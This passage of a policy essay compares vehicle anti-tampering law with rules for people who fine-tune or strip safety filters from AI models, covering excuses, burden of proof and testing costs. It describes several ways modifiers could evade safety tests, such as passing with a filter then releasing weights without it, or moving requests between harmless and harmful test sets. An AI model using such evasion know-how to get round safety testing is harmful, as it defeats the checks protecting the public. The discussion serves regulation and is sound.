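### Excuses for AI modifiers, and how people could abuse them

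**Safety research.** American vehicle rules include exemptions for testing, display and national security, listed in Lexaris' *40 CFR Part 85*. The United Kingdom took a similar approach to image generators in November 2025, when the government proposed an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection groups to test whether a model can produce child sexual abuse material. Testers need this protection because making such an image is a crime even if the aim is to prevent more from being made.

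Individual authorisation suits work that only a few organisations should do. It would be too slow for ordinary research on refusals, which students and independent researchers also carry out. A general exemption could let people doing this research build an unrestricted model, provided that they keep the weights secure and record everyone who receives a copy. Uploading the model publicly would break these conditions even if the uploader called it research, so nobody would need to examine their motives. The conditions can't stop a dishonest recipient from leaking the weights, but the record would list the people to question.

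**Specialist work.** Suppose a security company trains the chat model to write attack code for testing its clients' networks. The model's harmful-answer rate rises from 5% to 70% for computer crime but only from 5% to 6% for weapons. The company can explain the rise for computer crime. If the weapons rate had risen to 40%, the excuse should fail for weapons, because the company's work doesn't require those answers. The exception for emergency vehicles similarly requires both a particular kind of vehicle and a need connected with its job.

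The company could abuse this excuse by selling access to anyone who ticks a box marked "security professional". It should have to check its customers and offer the model as a service, without releasing the weights. The operator of the unfiltered deployment might also claim specialist need if the filter kept blocking nurses' questions about overdoses. But the operator switched off the whole filter, including the part that blocks questions about explosives. The rule on engine starting, which allows a device to go no further than starting requires, suggests the right limit. The operator could adjust the filter for medical questions and leave the rest running.

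**Needless refusals.** A modifier shouldn't need an excuse for fixing needless refusals if the tester scores harmless requests separately from harmful ones. But a modifier might call every refusal needless. Suppose the original model refuses 30% of harmless requests that sound dangerous. A careful modifier lowers this to 5%, while the harmful-answer rate rises from 5% to 6%. The maker of the unrestricted model lowers it to zero, but the harmful-answer rate rises to 90%. Both improved the model for honest users, and only the harmful-answer rate shows who went too far. The regulator must write both sets of test requests, because a modifier who chose them could move requests the model handles badly from one set to the other.

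**Replacement safeguards.** Some licences already let users replace one safeguard with another, and the first item in Bodine's list allows replacement parts that control emissions as well as the original does. If the hospital's own filter catches 60% of harmful answers, it lowers the system's rate of harmful answers from 8% to 3.2%. That is better than the chat model's 5% without a filter but worse than the 1% of the maker's filtered system. The replacement is therefore adequate only if the hospital started from the unfiltered model.

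A modifier could abuse this excuse by passing a test with a strong filter and then releasing the weights without it. Bodine's condition for tested parts addresses this by requiring tests on a vehicle with the identical alteration. For AI, the excuse should cover only the combination that the modifier both tested and supplies. A temporary loss of a safety feature needs no excuse. EPA's *Freedom to Fix* guidance lets people disable emission controls during a repair, and a model could likewise lose its refusals partway through training if the developer restored them before release.

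### Two ways to allocate the burden of proof

If the regulator had to prove everything, it would have to show both that the model had lost too much protection and that no excuse applied. It could easily test a public model, but it would struggle to prove that an anonymous uploader was not doing research, or that a private company had no replacement filter.

If the modifier had to prove everything, anyone who published a model without testing it would be in breach, even if the model had become safer. In close cases, such as the hospital's test with 500 requests per model, the modifier would lose because the test was too small to prove anything.

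Dividing the burden of proof is fairest. The regulator should prove the loss, since it can run the test, and the modifier should prove the excuse, since it has the training records and knows who uses the model. The English judge similarly required owners to prove reduced effectiveness and makers to prove an exception.

The size of the loss should also matter, as it does in the American rule on car emissions in cool weather, which treats a large excess as proof and a smaller one as a reason to investigate. A regulator that measured a rise of 85 points could presume a breach and ask the modifier for an excuse, but one that measured a rise of seven points should have to run a larger test before accusing anyone. A company that offers only an online service and refuses to hand over its configuration should lose the benefit of the doubt.

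### What a test-based safe harbour would cost

A safe harbour could protect anyone who tested a model before release, kept the results and stayed within the margin. In a hypothetical test, the developer sends the same 1,200 requests to the original and modified models. An AI judge grades the 2,400 answers at one cent each, which costs $24. A person checks 400 of them at two minutes each, which takes about 13 hours and costs $667 at $50 an hour. The total is about $690 per model.

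| Modifier | Models released per year | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | 50 | $34,500 |
| Small firm | 2 | $1,380 |
| Large distributor | 300 | $207,000 |

The small firm can afford this, although it may have nobody who knows how to run the test. The cost is minor for the large distributor, and the work is routine. The hobbyist would have to spend 13 hours a week checking answers or pay more than the hobby is worth. They would probably stop publishing or ignore the rule.

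A rule could help hobbyists by letting them rely on other people's tests, as EPA lets parts sellers do. This could work for quantization if the same program always turns the same original model into the same file, because the program's developer could test the result once for everybody. It wouldn't work for fine-tuning, because changing only the random seed can alter a model's harmful-answer rate.

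Another way is to delay the full test until a model has, say, 1,000 downloads. About half the models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 downloads, so most hobbyists would never need the full test. The site could run the $24 automated part on every upload, which should catch an unrestricted model on its first day. Someone could stay below the threshold by uploading the same model from several accounts, but a host can detect identical files. The delay should apply only to the test, so a hobbyist who knowingly published an unrestricted model would still break the law at the first download.

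American vehicle law is more lenient with individuals. In 2020 the maximum penalty for tampering was $48,192 for manufacturers and dealers but $4,819 for others. In June 2026 the White House's *Lowering the Cost of Living by Promoting the Freedom to Fix* told the EPA to consider giving low priority to civil cases against people who try in good faith to restore their own vehicles. Because a hobbyist's upload can spread as far as a company's, an AI regulator should instead base the testing duty and the penalty on how widely the model has spread, and reserve the most lenient treatment for people who never publish it.
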